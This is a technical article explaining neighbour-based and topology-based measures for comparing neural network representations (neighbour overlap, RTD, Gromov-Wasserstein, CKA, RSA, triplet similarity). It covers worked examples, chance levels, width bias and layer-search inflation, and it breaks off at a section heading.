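# Neighbourhood and topology-based measures of similarity between neural network representations

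## What do these measures compare?

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a series of intermediate vectors before it produces an output. Representational similarity measures compare these vectors across two networks or two layers of one network. Some of these measures treat two networks as similar if they place the same inputs close together. Neighbour overlap, representation topology divergence (RTD) and Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) comparison all build on this idea, but they use quite different amounts of information about which inputs are near each other.

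Researchers make such comparisons largely to learn whether a finding about one network holds for others. For example, if they know how one language model arranges its concepts, they may want to know whether another company's model, or the same model retrained from a different random start, arranges them the same way. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) first ask whether networks trained from different random starts learn the same representations. They also ask whether layers of different architectures correspond and whether different training data lead to different representations. Shared structure could also have practical uses. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, expect it to help with combining models and transferring what one has learned to another.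 Neighbour overlap is also the main evidence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) for the claim that increasingly capable models converge.

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that two models can give the same answers while using dissimilar representations. Comparing outputs alone would therefore not settle these questions.

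### Representations and paired inputs

When a network processes a set of inputs, each layer produces a vector for each input. The vectors from one layer form a table, which is the network's representation of those inputs at that layer. The table has n rows, one for each input, and d columns, one for each neuron. For example, a thousand images and a layer of 768 neurons give a table of 1,000 rows and 768 columns.

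Most of the measures below need n paired inputs, listed in the same order for both networks, so that row i of one representation, X, corresponds to row i of the other, Y. The two inputs in a pair need not be identical. For example, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares vision models with language models by pairing each image with its caption. The vector length d may differ between the two networks, but n must be the same. Only neighbour overlap uses k, the number of nearest neighbours considered for each input.

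### Why the coordinates do not line up

Subtracting one table from the other doesn't work as a comparison, even when the two have the same shape, because column 5 in one network has no particular relation to column 5 in the other. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer of a trained network, along with the weights that read from them, leaves every output unchanged but swaps two columns of the representation. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) identifies this lack of a natural correspondence between hidden neurons as a key challenge in analysing what networks have learned.

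Two representations can differ by more than the order of their coordinates. Suppose one network places two inputs at (3, 0) and (0, 4), and another places them at (0, 3) and (−4, 0). No coordinate agrees, yet the second arrangement is the first rotated by 90 degrees. Kornblith and colleagues argue that such rotations should not count as differences. If the random starting weights favour no direction, training on activations rotated by a fixed amount gives the same distribution of training runs as training on the originals, so there is no reason to expect two runs to end up with the same axes. Lu and colleagues cite supporting experiments in which the coordinates changed from one training run to the next but the angles between inputs persisted.

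### Distances instead of coordinates

In both pictures above, the two inputs are exactly 5 apart. That is the way out of the problem. Within each representation separately, measure the distance between every two inputs,

$$D_{ij} = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert ,$$

and then compare the two tables of distances. Each table has n rows and n columns whatever the value of d, so networks of different widths pose no difficulty. The table is symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, which leaves n(n−1)/2 separate distances: 499,500 of them for a thousand inputs. Rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole set of vectors changes none of them.

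A distance table no longer shows which neuron did what. For that reason, *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) describes it as an abstraction from the roles of individual neurons. Neuroscientists value this abstraction because it lets them compare two brains, or a brain and a model, without matching their neurons one to one.

A measure could ignore stretching as well as rotation. The argument for this is that the next layer of a network can undo any invertible linear change of its inputs, so such a change need not affect what the network computes. Kornblith and colleagues gave two arguments against it. First, they proved that if the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs (d ≥ n) and the n vectors are linearly independent, a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps must give every such representation the same score,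 because some map of this kind will carry the vectors onto any other n independent vectors. Second, they found that networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components (the directions along which the vectors vary most), and hence similar distances between inputs. A measure that ignores stretching discards that information. The measures discussed here all keep it, so a stretch along one axis can change all their scores.

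The choice of distance also matters. Euclidean distance and cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) are both common. They rank neighbours in the same order when the vectors are scaled to unit length, because the squared Euclidean distance is then twice the cosine distance. Without that scaling, the rankings can differ. Adding the same constant vector to every row changes the angles between rows but not their Euclidean distances.

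### A four-point example

One example, small enough to check by hand, illustrates all the measures. Two networks receive the same four inputs, A, B, C and D, and each network has a single neuron at the chosen layer. So n = 4, d = 1, and the inputs lie on a line. A, B, C and D are at 0, 1, 3 and 7 in representation X, and at 0, 2, 3 and 7 in representation Y.

Distances in X:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
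| **A** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| **C** | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **D** | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Distances in Y:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| **B** | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| **C** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| **D** | 7 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Only B has moved, by one unit. The three distances that involve B each differ by 1 between the tables, and the other three are the same. The six distances within each table are all different, so there are no ties to break.

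### Two measures that use every pair

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues brought to the comparison of neural networks, works with inner products instead of distances. Subtract the average vector from each representation, compute the inner product of every two rows, and call the resulting n-by-n tables K for X and L for Y. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these tables, read as two long vectors:

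$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}} .$$

Linear CKA, the usual version, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the tables agree up to a common factor. CKA belongs with the distance-based measures because the score can be computed from Euclidean distances alone, although they do not appear in the formula.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, is more direct. It lists the n(n−1)/2 distances of each representation in the same order and correlates the two lists. For the four-point example, each list has six entries. Pearson correlation compares the distances themselves, up to a linear rescaling. Spearman correlation replaces each distance with its rank in the list, so it compares only their order. The original version of RSA also used correlation to measure the dissimilarity of two inputs,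 by correlating their activations across neurons. Rotating a representation can change this measure, which is why Klabunde and colleagues do not list RSA in its default form as unaffected by rotation. RSA with Euclidean or cosine distances is unaffected.

### Three different questions

Neighbour overlap (mKNN, for "mutual k-nearest neighbours") measures how far the same inputs are neighbours in both representations. It is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that the two representations have in common, averaged over all inputs, and it runs from 0 to 1. Distances are used only to pick the neighbours, so a neighbour at distance 0.1 counts as much as one at distance 5, and an input that just misses the k nearest is not counted.

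Representation Topology Divergence (RTD) compares the distances at which clusters, loops and holes appear and disappear in two representations. In each representation, it links every two inputs that lie within some threshold of each other, as the threshold rises from zero. Each input starts alone, then clusters form and merge until all the inputs are connected. Loops and holes also form and fill in along the way (persistent homology studies these changes). RTD adds up the lengths of the threshold ranges over which the two representations differ. A larger value means less similarity, and there is no upper limit. Because inputs are paired across the representations, two representations that each split into five clusters at the same threshold still differ if the clusters contain different inputs.

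Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) comparison measures how well two sets of points, X and Y, can be matched by their distances alone. It ignores any known pairing between the points and searches over all correspondences for the one that makes the pairwise distances within X and within Y agree best. The GW distance is the mismatch that remains. If the pairing is known, the analyst can then check whether the search recovered it.

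*Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to discard the known pairs. One model might separate animals from vehicles but have no finer order within each group, while another also arranges the individual animals as people do. RSA can give both models similarly high correlations with human judgements, because the large distances between the groups dominate the lists of distances. Matching by distances alone pairs the second model's dog with the human dog, but for the first model it finds the right category and not the right animal.

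### What is local, and what each measure ignores

Of these measures, only neighbour overlap is strictly local, and only while k is small compared with n. RTD covers every distance scale from the closest pair upwards, and GW, CKA and RSA use all pairwise distances or inner products. Unlike neighbour overlap, RTD depends on the distances themselves, even though it is called topological, because clusters have to form at the same distance thresholds in both representations. Lin and Kriegeskorte use "topology" differently, for the graph that results from a single threshold, which is much closer to neighbour overlap.

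The measures differ in what has to agree as well as in scale. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate questions. Relational agreement requires only that the same inputs are related, while distance agreement requires the distances to match as well. Neighbour overlap is local and relational. CKA and the Pearson form of RSA are global and depend on numerical values, so either difference could explain a gap between their scores and neighbour overlap. RTD and GW are also global and distance-dependent.

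These differences show up in the changes to one representation that leave a score as it was. The table assumes Euclidean distances.

| Measure | Needs pairs | Rotation | Uniform rescaling | Order-preserving change of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap | yes | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| RTD | yes | unchanged | can change unless distances are normalised | can change |
| GW distance | no | unchanged | can change unless distances are normalised | can change |
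| CKA (linear) | yes | unchanged | unchanged | can change |
| RSA | yes | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged with Spearman, can change with Pearson |

The table's rescaling entry for RTD differs from that of Klabunde and colleagues, who list RTD as unaffected by scale. They assume that the analyst has first divided each distance table by a high quantile of its own entries, as is usual. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, regard that step as a heuristic that cannot fully remove scale effects across very different settings, and add that the raw score also depends strongly on the number of points. GW is also sensitive to scale, because it compares distances by subtraction, but it is the only measure in the table that stays the same when the rows of one representation are shuffled.

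An order-preserving change keeps distances in the same order from shortest to longest. For example, taking the square root of every distance in X turns the six values 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 into roughly 1, 1.41, 1.73, 2, 2.45 and 2.65. Every input keeps its neighbours in the same order, so for every k, neighbour overlap with any other representation does not change, even though the longest distance falls from seven times the shortest to less than three times. Shi and colleagues use this kind of change to show how CKA can fall while every neighbour set stays the same.

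The full table of distances determines the order of all distances, which determines how each input ranks the others, which determines its k nearest neighbours. Exact agreement at one step therefore guarantees agreement at all later steps, but not at earlier ones. If the distances agree only approximately, an input is certain to keep its k nearest neighbours only if the gap between its kth and (k+1)th smallest distances is more than twice the largest change in any of its distances. B does not meet this condition for k = 1. Its two closest points in X, A and C, are at distances 1 and 2, so the gap is 1, and its distances change by 1 between X and Y. This change makes C its nearest neighbour in Y.

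## How is neighbour overlap computed?

Neighbour overlap takes only a few lines of code to compute, but the analyst has to choose which layers to compare, how to prepare the vectors and which distance to use, and these choices vary between papers.

### The algorithm

1. Run the n paired inputs through both networks and record one vector per input at the chosen layer of each. The results are the representations X and Y.
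2. Prepare the vectors, for example by scaling each one to unit length.
3. For each input i, rank the other n − 1 inputs by their distance from i in X and keep the k nearest. Call this set N<sub>X</sub>(i). Do the same in Y to get N<sub>Y</sub>(i).
4. Count the inputs that appear in both sets and divide by k.
5. Average the result over all n inputs.

As a formula,

$$\mathrm{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k} .$$

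Step 3 searches the candidate set, which in this version contains every input except i. If i were included, it would be its own nearest neighbour in both representations, so the score could never fall below 1/k.

In the four-point example, A, B, C and D lie at 0, 1, 3 and 7 in X and at 0, 2, 3 and 7 in Y. Ranking the other three inputs from nearest to farthest gives:

| Input | Order in X | Order in Y | Shared at k = 1 | Shared at k = 2 |
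|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | B, C, D | B, C, D | 1 | 2 |
| **B** | A, C, D | C, A, D | 0 | 2 |
| **C** | B, A, D | B, A, D | 1 | 2 |
| **D** | C, B, A | C, B, A | 1 | 2 |

At k = 1, three of the four inputs keep their nearest neighbour, so the score is 3/4. At k = 2 it is 1, because B's two nearest neighbours are A and C in both representations and their order does not affect the score. At k = 3 the score is always 1, because each input has only three possible neighbours. A score therefore means little without k and n. Even unrelated representations score k/(n − 1) on average, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

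If two candidates are equally far from i and only one place is left, the set of k nearest neighbours is not well defined, so the computation needs a rule for breaking ties. Duplicate inputs are an obvious cause of such ties.

### Preparing the vectors

Many papers follow the protocol of *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which compares vision models with language models using k = 10 and 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. The models are transformers, which split an input into tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image) and compute a vector for each token at every layer. Neighbour overlap needs one vector per input, so the protocol averages the token vectors for each caption and uses the class token's vector for each image. The class token is an extra token that many vision models use to summarise the whole image.

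Using only the last token of each caption gave no strong sign of alignment. But in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) also used last-token vectors, to compare language models with one another, and found plenty of agreement. So a low score under one way of summarising the tokens does not rule out agreement under another.

The protocol also clamps activations above the 95th percentile to that level. Transformers tend to develop a few activations that are far larger than the rest. Euclidean distance sums squared differences over all coordinates, so without clamping, these few alone can determine which inputs are neighbours.

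Rotating a representation does not change neighbour overlap, but it can if the values are clamped afterwards, because clamping limits each coordinate separately. Suppose the limit is 2. Clamping turns the vector (3, 0) into (2, 0), which has length 2. If the same vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes roughly (2.12, 2.12), and clamping turns it into (2, 2), which has length 2.83.

Finally, the protocol scales each vector to unit length, so that the inner product ranks neighbours in the same order as Euclidean and cosine distance. Without this scaling, a few distant vectors can sharply lower neighbour overlap based on inner products. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* by comparing a representation with a copy in which they had moved 2% of the vectors in random directions. As they moved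 those vectors farther away, the overlap fell almost to zero with inner products but stayed near 1 with Euclidean distance.

A very long vector has a large inner product with every input whose vector points even slightly in its direction, so it enters the neighbour lists of a large part of the dataset and pushes out the real neighbours. Soares and colleagues describe the inner product as standard in implementations of the measure. Scaling to unit length removes this problem by making all vectors equally long, so their result is mainly a warning against skipping that step.

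Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model should correspond to which layer of a language model, so *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* scores every pair of layers and reports the highest value. Deeper models have more pairs, and Gröger and colleagues show that this alone raises the maximum, even for unrelated representations.

### Earlier uses, and a confusion of names

Researchers counted shared neighbours in word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word, before they applied the idea to large networks. In *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018) defined a word's stability as the fraction of its ten nearest neighbours that two embeddings share. If the embeddings differ only in their random initialisation, low stability means that the word's neighbours depend partly on that initialisation.

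*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* presents its measure for comparing network layers as a variant of earlier ones, including the nearest-neighbour measures in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues. Comparisons of layers were already common by then, often with CKA or related measures. According to Wolfram and Schein, most of these comparisons were within one model, between retrained copies of one architecture, or limited to image networks and very small language models.

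In the published name, "mutual k-nearest neighbours", "mutual" means that j is among the nearest neighbours of i in both representations. It does not mean that i is also among the nearest neighbours of j. In the four-point example at k = 1, D's nearest neighbour is C in both representations, which counts as agreement even though C's nearest neighbour is B in both.

In single-cell biology, "mutual nearest neighbours" does have the reciprocal meaning. To combine measurements from two experiments, Haghverdi, Lun and colleagues (2018) pair a cell from one with a cell from the other if each is among the other's nearest neighbours across the two sets. Both sets must share the same coordinates, but no pairing needs to be known in advance. The matched cells are then used to correct for differences between the experiments. Neighbour overlap, by contrast, needs known pairs, never measures a distance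 between a point of X and a point of Y, and produces a score.

### Variants that still count neighbours

**Jaccard overlap** divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of different inputs in the two sets together. If s of the k neighbours are shared, the two sets together contain 2k − s inputs. For a single input with overlap o = s/k, this gives

$$J = \frac{s}{2k-s} = \frac{o}{2-o}, \qquad o = \frac{2J}{1+J} .$$

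If two sets of k = 10 nearest neighbours share seven members, their overlap is 7/k = 0.7, but their Jaccard overlap is 7/13, or about 0.54. Comparing numbers across papers requires knowing which measure each paper used, which can be unclear. The appendix of *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, for example, describes its measure as "intersection over union" (Jaccard) in a summary table, but its formula divides by k.

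The conversion holds for each input but not for averages. Suppose two inputs each have half their neighbours in common across the two representations. The mean overlap is 0.5 and the mean Jaccard overlap is 1/3. If one input instead has all its neighbours in common and the other has none, both means are 0.5. The mean Jaccard overlap is therefore higher when the same total overlap is concentrated in fewer inputs.

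At k = 1, **cycle-kNN** takes the nearest neighbour of i in X, finds that neighbour's nearest neighbour in Y, and checks whether that point is i. In the four-point example, B's nearest neighbour in X is A, and A's nearest neighbour in Y is B, so B succeeds. C also succeeds, while A and D fail, so the score is 1/2.

With this variant, a representation can score below 1 when compared with itself. In X, D's nearest neighbour is C, but C's nearest neighbour is B, so D fails even when Y is an exact copy of X. The score depends partly on whether the two representations agree and partly on how often neighbours are mutual within them. For k above 1, if one successful return is enough for an input to count, swapping X and Y can also change the score.

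**CKNNA**, short for centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment, is a cross between neighbour overlap and CKA. It uses the same tables of centred inner products as CKA, K and L, but sums only over neighbours:

$$\mathrm{CKNNA} = \frac{S(K,L)}{\sqrt{S(K,K)\,S(L,L)}}, \qquad S(K,L)=\sum_{i\neq j}\alpha_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij} ,$$

where α<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if j is among the k nearest neighbours of i in both representations, and 0 otherwise. As k grows towards the full set, fewer pairs drop out and the score approaches CKA. Going the other way, if every product K<sub>ij</sub>L<sub>ij</sub> is replaced by 1, the sum S(K, L) simply counts shared neighbours and equals n × k × mKNN. CKNNA therefore differs from neighbour overlap in giving more weight to some shared neighbours than to others, according to their inner products.

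The denominator can be read in two ways. Soares and colleagues use the neighbours shared by X and Y in all three sums, so two representations that share very few neighbours can still score close to 1 if their inner products agree on those few. The notation of *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* suggests that S(K, K) runs over the neighbours in X alone and S(L, L) over those in Y alone. On that reading, every neighbour that is not shared adds to the denominator but not the numerator, so poor overlap lowers the score.

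**Rank-based scores** also consider the order of the neighbours. Suppose an input's three nearest neighbours are a, b, c in one representation and c, a, b in the other. Neighbour overlap is 1 because both lists contain the same neighbours. LCS-kNN finds the longest sequence of neighbours that appears in the same order in both lists (here a, b) and divides its length by the length of the list, which gives 2/3. Edit-kNN counts the changes needed to turn one list into the other. Both scores remain informative when k covers the whole candidate set, where neighbour overlap is always 1. However, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* lists them as too slow to compute.

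The same paper compared 78 vision models with one another using these variants, CKA and several other measures. Most of the measures ranked the pairs of models in much the same order. The choice of measure made more difference in comparisons between vision and language models.

### Triplets, and agreement at every k

Neighbour overlap at a single k does not measure how the inputs within a neighbour set are arranged. If ten inputs form two clusters of five that are very far apart, and k = 4, the neighbours of each input are the other four members of its cluster, however they are arranged. Soares and colleagues use a similar construction to show that swapping the positions of inputs within a cluster need not lower the score.

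An alternative is the triplet similarity index (TSI). For an anchor input i and two other inputs, j and l, one of the two is closer to i in each representation. TSI is the share of all such triplets for which the closer input is the same in both representations. It ranges from 0 to 1, and unrelated representations score about 1/2.

In the four-point example, each anchor has three pairs of other inputs to compare, which makes twelve comparisons. Only one differs between X and Y: from B, A is closer than C in X but farther in Y. TSI is therefore 11/12.

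A TSI of exactly 1 is equivalent to a neighbour overlap of 1 at every k from 1 to n − 2, as long as no anchor has two candidates at the same distance. The argument is short in both directions:

- If every comparison agrees, each anchor ranks the other inputs in the same order in both representations. The first k inputs in that order are then the same, whatever k is.
- If the neighbour sets agree at every k, then k = 1 fixes the nearest neighbour. The set at k = 2 adds one more input, which must be the second nearest in both representations, and so on. After n − 2 steps only one input is left, so it must come last in both. The orders are identical, and so is every comparison.

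All values of k are needed. In the four-point example, the neighbour sets agree at k = 2 and k = 3, but the disagreement at k = 1 keeps TSI below 1.

Below perfect agreement there is only an inequality. Soares and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{TSI} \le \frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{2}}\sum_{k=1}^{n-2} k\cdot \mathrm{mKNN}_k ,$$

where the right-hand side is a weighted average of neighbour overlap at different values of k. To see why it holds, consider one anchor. The weighted average falls short of 1 in proportion to half the total number of places by which the candidates move between the two orders. TSI falls short in proportion to the number of pairs whose order is reversed. Swapping two adjacent candidates undoes one reversal and moves two candidates by one place each, so the total movement is at most twice the number of reversals. For the four points the two sides are equal: (1 × 3/4 + 2 ×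 1)/3 = 11/12.

The weights grow with k, so with 1,000 inputs, the values of k from 1 to 10 together receive about 0.01% of the total weight. This makes TSI a global measure, although a relational one. TSI and neighbour overlap are equivalent at exactly 1, but a high TSI below 1 is weak evidence of agreement about close neighbours. For example, if 10,000 inputs form 100 tight, well-separated clusters of 100 and are shuffled at random within each cluster, neighbour overlap at k = 10 falls to about 0.1. TSI stays at 0.99 or above, because the shuffling can only reverse comparisons in which both candidates belong to the same cluster, and these are about 1% of the total.

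TSI is also closely related to Kendall's tau (τ), an older statistic that measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. When there are no ties, TSI is the average of (τ + 1)/2 over all anchors.

### What it costs

Computing the distances accounts for almost all the computation in neighbour overlap. Each representation has n(n − 1)/2 distances, and each takes about d operations, so the time grows with n²d. Finding the k nearest neighbours of every input takes roughly another n² operations, and comparing the lists takes only about nk. For n = 1,024 inputs and vectors of length d = 4,096, the distances require around two billion multiplications per representation, which an ordinary computer can handle easily.

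Memory can be the first limit, because a full table of distances for 50,000 inputs has 2.5 billion entries and fills 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. An analyst can avoid storing the table by processing a few rows at a time and keeping only the neighbour lists. Scoring random batches and averaging the results takes even fewer computing resources, but it leaves each input with fewer candidate neighbours, which changes what the score measures.

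Computing TSI naively takes about n³ comparisons for n inputs. Soares and colleagues reduce the exact calculation to the order of n² log n by sorting. They can also estimate TSI from randomly chosen triplets, and about 18,400 are enough to come within 0.01 of the true value with 95% probability, regardless of n. Neighbour overlap has no equally simple shortcut, because finding an input's nearest neighbours means searching the whole candidate set.

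### Comparing the layers of language models

Wolfram and Schein used neighbour overlap to ask whether different language models process text in similar stages. They took 24 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are public) from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and TII, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 texts from OpenWebText, a collection of mostly news articles, through every model and recorded each layer's output vector for the last token. They then computed the neighbour overlap between every pair of layers from different models, using cosine distance and k = 10.

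The models have 1,010 layers in total, which makes about 485,000 pairs of layers from different models. Comparing all the pairs takes less computation than that number suggests, because each layer needs only one neighbour search. After that, each pair only requires comparing the two layers' neighbour lists.

One of their examples is a text about ice climbing. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, two models from different companies, shared seven of its ten nearest neighbours. Many of these neighbouring texts ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so the two layers may have been responding to something superficial. Layer 30 of Llama had none of those ten neighbours. It shared six of its ten with layer 40 of Gemma, and the authors found no obvious feature linking those texts.

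The same pattern appeared across the models. In a grid of two models' scores, with one model's layers along each side, the high values form a band along the diagonal. This means that layers agree most when they are about the same fraction of the way through their models. The match in depth is only approximate. For example, layer 10 of Llama's 32 (31% of the way through) matches layer 20 of Gemma's 42 (48%). When Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) is compared with Mistral-7B (32 layers), the early layers correspond almost one to one, and a long stretch of the larger model's middle layers corresponds to a few layers of the smaller one.

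Wolfram and Schein tested the pattern by comparing the average score near the diagonal with the average elsewhere. The average near the diagonal was higher for all 276 pairs of models. An ordinary t-test gave p-values of at most 8 × 10⁻⁷, but that test assumes the cells of the grid are independent, which they clearly are not, because neighbouring layers of a model are similar. They also built scrambled grids from 5-by-5 blocks of the original, which preserves the similarity between adjacent layers but removes any large-scale pattern. The largest p-value was then 0.0048, or 0.015 with 10-by-10 blocks.

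This is good evidence that the band is real, and it is harder to explain away than a single high score. If the texts had obvious neighbours that any model would find, layers at all depths should agree with one another. However, the 24 models are not independent, because several are instruction-tuned versions of others on the list, meaning that a developer trained the same model further to follow instructions.

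The band also depends on the texts. It was weak when one model read English book passages and the other read their German translations, and it disappeared when the texts were random strings of characters. With random strings, early and late layers all agreed with one another because they grouped the strings by their last few characters, while the middle layers of different models hardly agreed at all.

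## What score do unrelated representations get?

Two unrelated representations still score above zero on most similarity measures. Their score depends on the measure, the number of inputs and, for some measures, the width of the networks. A score of 0.4 can therefore indicate strong agreement or none. To interpret the score, an analyst needs the chance level, which is the score expected when inputs in one representation are randomly paired with inputs in the other.

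### The chance level of neighbour overlap

Suppose that an input's k nearest neighbours in X have no bearing on its k nearest neighbours in Y. Each set then amounts to a random choice of k inputs from the other n − 1. Any given member of the first set has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being in the second set too. The first set has k members, so the expected number of shared neighbours is k²/(n − 1), and dividing by k gives

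$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{mKNN}] = \frac{k}{n-1} .$$

For k = 10 and n = 1,024, this is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098. About 91% of the inputs have no neighbours in common between the two representations, and nearly all the rest have exactly one.

The formula holds even when the vectors are not random. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) contains a version that keeps both sets of neighbour lists fixed and randomises only the pairing. If j is a neighbour of i in X, a random pairing is equally likely to match j with any of the n − 1 rows of Y not matched with i, and k of those rows are neighbours of i's row. The average over all possible pairings is therefore exactly k/(n − 1), however the vectors are arranged. For SigLIP, a model that represents both images and text, the formula gives 0.010002 with k = 50 and n = 5,000, and the measured average over 256 random pairings was 0.010004.

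In the four-point example, the chance level is 1/3 at k = 1, 2/3 at k = 2 and 1 at k = 3. The actual scores were 3/4, 1 and 1. Four inputs allow only 24 pairings, so we can list them all. At k = 1, four pairings score 0, twelve score 1/4, four score 1/2 and four score 3/4, which averages to 1/3. A random pairing would therefore match the true pairing's score of 3/4 one time in six, so that score is weak evidence of agreement even though it is more than twice the chance level.

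Some studies use small sets of inputs. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) compares the 15 nearest neighbours among 108 sentences, which gives a chance level of 15/107, or 14%. An overlap of 14% is therefore no evidence of similarity in this study, though it would be far above chance among a million sentences.

One simple correction is to subtract the chance level and rescale, so that random pairing gives 0 on average and perfect agreement still gives 1:

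$$\frac{\mathrm{mKNN}-c}{1-c}, \qquad c=\frac{k}{n-1} .$$

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses this version to compare language models. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, this version lowers a score by less than 0.01. It doesn't change the ranking of model pairs if k and n are fixed, because c is then the same for every pair.

### Why wider networks get higher CKA scores

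The analyst chooses k, but the network's architecture fixes d, and the chance level of CKA depends on d. CKA compares two tables of inner products, K and L. The diagonal of each table holds every input's inner product with itself, which is the squared length of its vector. If the coordinates are independent random numbers with variance 1, a diagonal entry is about d, while the other entries are typically about √d in size. As d grows, the diagonal dominates both tables, so they become more similar and CKA approaches 1. This happens even though the off-diagonal entries, the only ones that carry information about which inputs resemble each other, are unrelated.

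Gröger and colleagues show that this chance level grows in proportion to d/n to leading order. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an older approximation that also covers wide vectors. When both representations have the same width, it simplifies to d/(d + n + 1). For n = 1,024, the approximation gives:

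| Vector length d | Chance level of CKA | Chance level of neighbour overlap (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.0098 |
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.0098 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.0098 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.0098 |

These values are for vectors that vary equally in all directions. The vectors of a trained network usually vary mostly along fewer directions, and the number of these directions is called the effective dimension. Shi and colleagues find the largest CKA baselines in the layers with the largest effective dimension. The inflation in real networks is therefore probably smaller than in the table, but it has the same cause.

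Width also raises the score when two representations do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two representations share only part of their signal, the CKA measured on a fixed number of inputs approaches 1 as d grows, however small the shared part is. With unlimited inputs, it would be below 1. They also looked for the effect in two families of image models, DINOv2 and AugReg, where models in the same family differ only in width. With 1,024 images, a high quantile of the CKA scores under random pairing rose with the combined width of the two models (a correlation of 0.88). So CKA can be higher for a pair of large models than for a pair of small ones, even if the large models agree no better.

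Murphy and colleagues demonstrated the problem by comparing a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random tables that had 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while a debiased version, which removes the contribution of the diagonal, stayed at zero. They then compared two image networks with recordings of brain activity from people looking at the same images. Shuffling the recordings, so that they no longer matched the images, lowered ordinary CKA only slightly for fMRI scans and not at all for MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled recordings. With the recordings in the correct order, it was slightly positive for fMRI but still zero for MEG. Without the shuffled comparison, the ordinary scores would have looked like evidence that the networks and the brain had much in common.

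According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), the debiased version can give a score that is far too low when the data include only a sample of the neurons, even if the full representations agree perfectly. This matters more for brain recordings than for artificial networks, where the analyst can record every neuron.

RSA largely avoids the width problem because it correlates two lists of distances, and a correlation subtracts each list's average. The lists therefore don't count as similar merely because all their distances are large. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, RSA stayed near zero for unrelated representations at every width.

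### Searching for the best pair of layers

Many studies report the highest score among all pairs of layers, which inflates the result in a second way. If the models have L<sub>A</sub> and L<sub>B</sub> layers, the reported score is the highest of M = L<sub>A</sub>L<sub>B</sub> scores, and the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one.

To bound the effect, suppose that every pair of layers has the same chance level μ, and that the probability of a chance score exceeding μ by t or more is at most exp(−t²/2σ²), where σ describes how widely the scores spread. The probability that at least one of the M scores exceeds μ by that much is then at most M times as large. This limit stays above 1, and so rules nothing out, until t reaches σ√(2 log M). From there it falls quickly. Gröger and colleagues turn this into a bound on the expected maximum,

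$$\mathbb{E}[\text{maximum}] \le \mu + 3\sigma\sqrt{\log M} .$$

The argument works even if the scores depend on one another, as they do when neighbouring layers are similar. The term √(log M) grows slowly with the number of layer pairs, M. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs. An 80-layer model and a 40-layer model have 3,200, about 22 times as many, but √(log M) is only 27% larger.

Layer search raises the chance level of neighbour overlap only slightly in absolute terms. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, chance scores have a standard deviation of about 0.001 if the overlaps of different inputs vary independently. The best of 3,200 independent, normally distributed scores lies about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, which would raise the chance level from 0.0098 to about 0.013. Layer search alone therefore could not plausibly produce an overlap as high as 0.15. CKA is more vulnerable because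 its chance level differs between layers, contrary to the assumption of a single μ, so taking the maximum favours the layers with the highest chance levels.

### Calibration by shuffling

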